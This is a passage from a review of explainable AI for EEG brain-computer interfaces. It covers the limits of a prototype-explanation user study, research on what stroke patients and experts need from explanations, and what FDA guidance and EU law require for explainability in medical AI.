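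The improvement is large, but the study does not show that the explanations caused it. No group received the predictions without the prototypes, so users may simply have followed the system's suggestions. Experts also largely agreed on the segments used, so the system was less likely to make errors than in daily practice. A fuller test would add a group that sees only the predictions. It would also include enough wrong predictions to show whether prototypes help users reject them or make them more convincing, which could do harm even if prototypes raise accuracy when the system is right.

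The number of participants was also small, with eight of the 13 people invited finishing both stages. The segments came from stored recordings, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The result supports using prototypes in a training or reading aid for non-specialists. Attribution maps would need their own reading study, because a coloured map of the head gives a clinician much less to check than an example of a similar EEG.

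### What patients and experts need

Most explanations of BCIs serve the people who build them. *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces* (Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena, 2023) reviewed 84 papers published since 2015. The most common purpose was to justify what a model had learned by comparing it with physiology, followed by improving or debugging the model. Only two papers dealt with usability and control. The review proposes that developers first decide who needs an explanation and why. A game may need little explanation, a doctor needs a reason for a diagnosis, and the user of an assistive device needs to know how to control it better.

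That proposal is based on a reading of the literature, not on asking users, which others have begun to do. Kim, Choo, Park and colleagues (2023) focused on experts in *Designing an XAI interface for BCI experts*. For patients, Rajpura (2026) argues in *Human-centered explainable AI for brain-computer interface-driven rehabilitation* that current stroke rehabilitation systems often lack explanations that would help people correct themselves, judge how much to trust the system, and train without a therapist.

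Rajpura worked with three stroke survivors, all with moderate to severe aphasia (impaired language), and three caregivers. The survivors found it hard to say what kind of explanation they wanted without support. It helped to compare the system's state to the signal bars on a mobile phone, offer two options, and allow 15 to 30 seconds for an answer. *From Dyad to Triad* (2026) also aims to establish which explanations stroke rehabilitation requires.

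Three survivors are too few to show how common their needs are, but what they need suggests that a scalp map is the wrong display for many patients. Someone practising at home needs to know whether the last attempt failed because of a poor signal, low decoder confidence or weak imagery. Each cause calls for a different response, and a bright C3 on the map does not distinguish them. Developers could still use attributions themselves to check that the feedback follows the intended rhythm.

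This work has not tested whether explanations improve adherence or recovery. Rajpura plans trials of 6 to 12 weeks in rehabilitation centres. The studies of depression, abnormal recordings and critical care all used existing recordings, and none followed patients whose care depended on an explanation, so they offer no prospective evidence of benefit to patients.

### What regulators require

Barnett and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union, through its data protection law, have called for interpretability and explainability in medical AI. The rules are less specific than this suggests, and none requires attribution maps.

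In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses signals from a recording device, so adding an explanation to a seizure detector would not exempt it. The FDA's 2021 guidance on brain-computer interfaces covers implanted devices, not scalp electrode caps. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers tell users about a model's inputs and outputs, performance and known limitations. FDA guidance does not bind companies.

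The EU's data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made without human involvement. A seizure alarm that a doctor reviews would usually not count. The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Makers must design these systems so that the people who deploy them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output.

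An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't specify what form the explanation must take, so a display of similar past cases could serve as well as a scalp map.
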